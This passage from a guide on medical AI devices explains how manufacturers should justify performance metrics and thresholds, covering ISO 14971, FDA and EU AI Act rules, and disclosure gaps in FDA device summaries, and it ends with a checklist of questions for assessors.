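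Even a fair comparison between model and clinician may not show whether the model helps patients. In the same example of automation bias, the model found more cases than the clinicians did, yet the clinicians found fewer with its help than without it. Patients need the service to find more cases with the model than without it, while keeping false alarms at an acceptable level. Where a manufacturer can run a trial of the service with and without the model, it should do so, even if it has already compared the model alone with clinicians. That earlier comparison is reasonable support for starting the trial.

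### What the rules require

Rules on medical AI can impose two duties that are easily confused. A duty to report requires the manufacturer to disclose a performance figure, and a duty to justify also requires it to explain why that figure suits the device. A manufacturer could meet the duty to report with an AUROC of 0.85 even if nobody can tell what that means for patients.

| Rule | Duty to report a metric | Duty to justify it | Force |
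|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971, risk management for medical devices | Names no metric | Indirect: the manufacturer must show that the remaining risk meets its own criteria | International standard, third edition 2019 |
| FDA controls for retinal diagnostic software | Sensitivity, specificity, PPV and NPV, with confidence intervals | Not stated | Binding for that type of device |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, January 2025 | Performance with confidence intervals, and results for subgroups | Reviewers may ask for reasons | Recommendations |
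| EU AI Act | Accuracy levels and metrics, in the instructions for use | A description of why the metrics are appropriate, in the technical documentation | From 2 August 2028 for medical devices in the high-risk class |
| DCB0129, clinical safety standard in England | Names no metric | Indirect: the safety case must cover each hazard | Mandatory for makers of health software |
| NHS Digital's machine-learning guidance | Recommends several metrics | Explicit | Guidance |

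#### Risk management

Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, reduces the risks that exceed the criteria and keeps collecting information once the device is on sale. A statement of risk therefore includes how many patients are harmed and how badly, such as four patients a year who don't get timely tests, with an estimate of what the delay does to them. A sensitivity of 98% is not yet a statement of risk because it includes neither. ISO 14971 uses "hazard" to mean a potential source of harm, whereas what this guide calls a hazard is closer to the standard's "hazardous situation".

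#### The United States

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it also set conditions for later retinal software of the same type, including the four metrics in the table. Naming the metrics in advance stops manufacturers from choosing only those on which their software does well. But the conditions contain no minimum values, so each manufacturer still has to propose what performance is good enough.

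Most devices reach the American market by another route, 510(k) clearance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of 903 AI devices (97%) had this clearance. It means the FDA judged a device substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, not that the device was shown to improve patients' outcomes, as AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* explains. A new device can therefore take over its predecessor's metric and performance level without anyone reconsidering the hazard, even if the first manufacturer chose 85% because it was a round number.

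#### The European Union

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to justify a metric. Article 15 requires manufacturers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the intended purpose. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to explain why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system. Hospitals normally see only the declaration and have to ask for the explanation, which goes to the bodies that assess and supervise the device.

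These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, moved the date for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 and left Annex IV unchanged. A system already on the market by the 2028 date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and assessment procedures.

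The duties may change before they apply. The same regulation allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where product-specific law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal of 16 December 2025, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists as COM(2025) 1023, would rewrite medical device law and change how the AI Act refers to it. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the proposal would make device law the main framework for these products.

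Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that proposal on 3 December 2026. TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks, but the concern is directly relevant to metrics. If the final law exempts medical devices from the AI Act's detailed requirements without adding similar ones, Europe's clearest duty to explain a metric would disappear before any device manufacturer had to comply with it.

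Voluntary certificates do not fill the gap. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, notes that ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, governs an organisation's processes, not the marketing of a specific system. A certified company can still choose the wrong metric for a particular disease.

#### England

In England, DCB0129 requires a manufacturer to keep a log of hazards and write a clinical safety case. A companion standard, DCB0160, places similar duties on the organisation that uses the software. Neither was written for machine learning. A manufacturer that has listed missed cases as a hazard will find it hard to complete the safety case without an argument about sensitivity. However, the explicit request to justify a metric comes from NHS Digital's guidance, which is not a mandatory standard.

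### What American device summaries disclose

The FDA publishes summaries of the devices it authorises, so outsiders can check how much manufacturers report publicly. Of the summaries for the 691 AI devices cleared through 2023, 166 (24.0%) gave sensitivity and 152 gave specificity. Only three, under 1%, included patients' outcomes. Nearly half did not describe the study's design, and 95.5% lacked demographic information. Reporting was only a little better for the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, with 29.2% of summaries giving both sensitivity and specificity.

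Windecker and colleagues examined 903 devices listed up to August 2024. Summaries for 505 of them reported a clinical performance study, 218 stated that there had been none, and the other 180 didn't mention one. Of the 505, 183 (36.2%) gave sensitivity and 82 gave an AUROC. Those 183 are only 20.3% of all 903 devices, so the 36.2% isn't clear evidence of an improvement on 24.0%.

A few of those devices had a high AUROC but very low sensitivity or specificity, as one would expect if the threshold were poorly chosen. A buyer who saw only the AUROC could not have detected this problem.

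Studies of patients' outcomes are rarer still. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* describes a 2026 analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues of all 1,357 AI devices cleared by 5 December 2025. They searched a trial registry and a database of medical papers for each device, and could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial and three (0.2%) to a study of outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions.

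These figures show that a hospital usually cannot judge an American device from public documents. They don't show that manufacturers failed to measure sensitivity or had no reasons for their metrics. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA releases only summaries, which leave out most of what applicants submit. Sensitivity also doesn't apply to many of the devices. Of 211 devices in the update, 58 were in a category for processing and managing medical images, and software that sharpens a scan, for example, doesn't detect disease. Among devices that do, the share that disclose sensitivity is probably higher than 24%.

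The search for outcome studies could also have missed trials listed in other registries or reported under a different product name. But only dozens of missed trials would change the conclusion much.

The lack of a reported clinical study does not show that a device is dangerous. In Windecker and colleagues' data, only 30% of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the rest. But two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with about a quarter of the others, so many of the recalls may have had nothing to do with the model's errors.

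A published sensitivity of 95% also doesn't prove that anyone asked how many misses were acceptable. For either kind of device, a hospital should request the full justification before it signs a contract. Hospitals have less to start from in Europe, which has no dedicated public list of AI medical devices.

### Two thresholds for ovarian tumours

Two of the ovarian tumour studies described earlier show the difference between a threshold with a clinical reason and one without.

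Van Calster and colleagues based the 10% threshold for ADNEX on a choice of operation and a stated harm ratio, and checked that the model was worth using across the range of thresholds clinicians prefer. A surgeon who disagrees with the ratio can find another threshold and look at the results there.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used a threshold of 19.2%, the prevalence in their training data, to compare moving the threshold with resampling. It worked well for that comparison, but they did not offer it as a clinical choice. A hospital that copied it would be treating a missed cancer as about four times as bad as a false alarm, even though nobody had judged that to be the right ratio.

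The two thresholds differ by only nine points, and a reader who saw just the resulting sensitivities could not tell which threshold someone had thought about.

### Signs of a weak justification

An assessor rarely has time to rebuild a manufacturer's argument from the beginning, but asking the questions below is quicker. A manufacturer that has properly justified its metrics should be able to answer most of them with a number, a name or a date.

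| Sign | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| The metric is "widely used" or "standard in the field" | What happens to a patient whom the model gets wrong, and how does this metric count that patient? |
| The only result is an AUROC | At our threshold, how many of our patients would you miss each year, and how many would you falsely alarm? |
| The minimum is a round number with no source | How many misses a year does it allow, and who accepted them? |
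| The threshold is 50%, or equal to the prevalence | How many false alarms does it treat as being as bad as one missed case? |
| A high sensitivity has no confidence interval | How many patients with the disease were in the test? |
| The model is "as good as clinicians" | Does the whole service find more patients with the model than without it? |
| The requirement has no date, or a later date than the test | When did you fix the minimum and the threshold, and how many earlier tests did the model fail? |
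| The argument relies on clinicians to catch errors | Who measured how often they do so when they can see the model's output? |
| The list of gaps is empty | For which patients have you not yet shown that it works? |
| The manufacturer answers with a clearance or a certificate | Which part of that process examined the choice of metric? |
| Nothing would lead to a review | What result would make you withdraw the model? |
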